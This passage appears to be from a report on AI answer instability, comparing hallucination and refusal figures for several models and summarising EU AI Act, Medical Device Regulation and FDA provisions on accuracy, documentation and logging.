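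The rate was 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). The 59 percent applies only to the questions that GPT-6.2 Astra failed to answer correctly, so it isn't the share of all the model's answers that are wrong.

The firm also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. From this and the other published figures, one can work out roughly what four models do with 100 questions:

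| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

Fable 5.2 gives 31 more right answers than Argon and 10 more wrong ones. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

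This test is about missing knowledge, not noise. It uses each question only once, in one wording, so it can't show whether an answer would change. Wording can also affect whether a model declines to answer, as it did for Qwen-3 1.7B on TruthfulQA.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places most of its relevant duties on high-risk systems. These include systems for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and some AI in products already covered by EU safety law. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for the products. A general chatbot that answers a medical question usually isn't high-risk, so these duties don't cover it.

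Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently. These systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. The article sets no maximum flip rate and doesn't require a system to test each answer by perturbing its input.

The EU's separate law on medical devices, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, requires software to be designed for repeatability and reliability in line with its intended use. It also requires makers of diagnostic devices to state the limits of their accuracy. These duties also apply to the device as a whole rather than to individual results.

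The three groups that need information about instability need different things, and the law treats them differently.

When users get an unstable answer, they need a short message explaining that the answer changed, what made it change, and what to check. Article 14 of the AI Act comes closest to requiring this. Under it, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard it when necessary. A message about instability could help meet this duty, but the article doesn't prescribe one.

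US guidance, which isn't binding, goes slightly further for one kind of noise. The Food and Drug Administration's 2022 guidance on clinical decision-support software, revised in January 2026, recommended telling clinicians about missing, corrupted or unexpected input data. That could cover a blurred scan, but not an answer that changes with the wording of the question.

The organization that deploys the system should be told about instability in the documentation. Article 13 requires instructions that state the accuracy and robustness found in testing, and the foreseeable circumstances that could reduce them. The voluntary 2024 transparency principles for medical devices from the US, Canadian and British regulators recommend describing a device's performance and limitations. To be useful to a hospital, the documentation should give the flip rate for each kind of noise, the number of copies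 tested, the threshold for a warning, the share of warnings that are false and the error rate among answers without a warning.

A system should report unstable answers to its developer through its logs. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically so that providers can identify risks and monitor the system in use. Providers and deployers must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The article doesn't explicitly require the logs to record when a small change to the input changes the answer. To investigate an unstable answer, a developer needs the original input, the altered copies, every answer, the model version, the numerical settings, and a record of whether the user saw a warning and what the user did next. The developer can also use these records to check whether an operator tested some applicants with stronger perturbations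 than others. The records may contain medical or financial data, so the operator has to restrict access.
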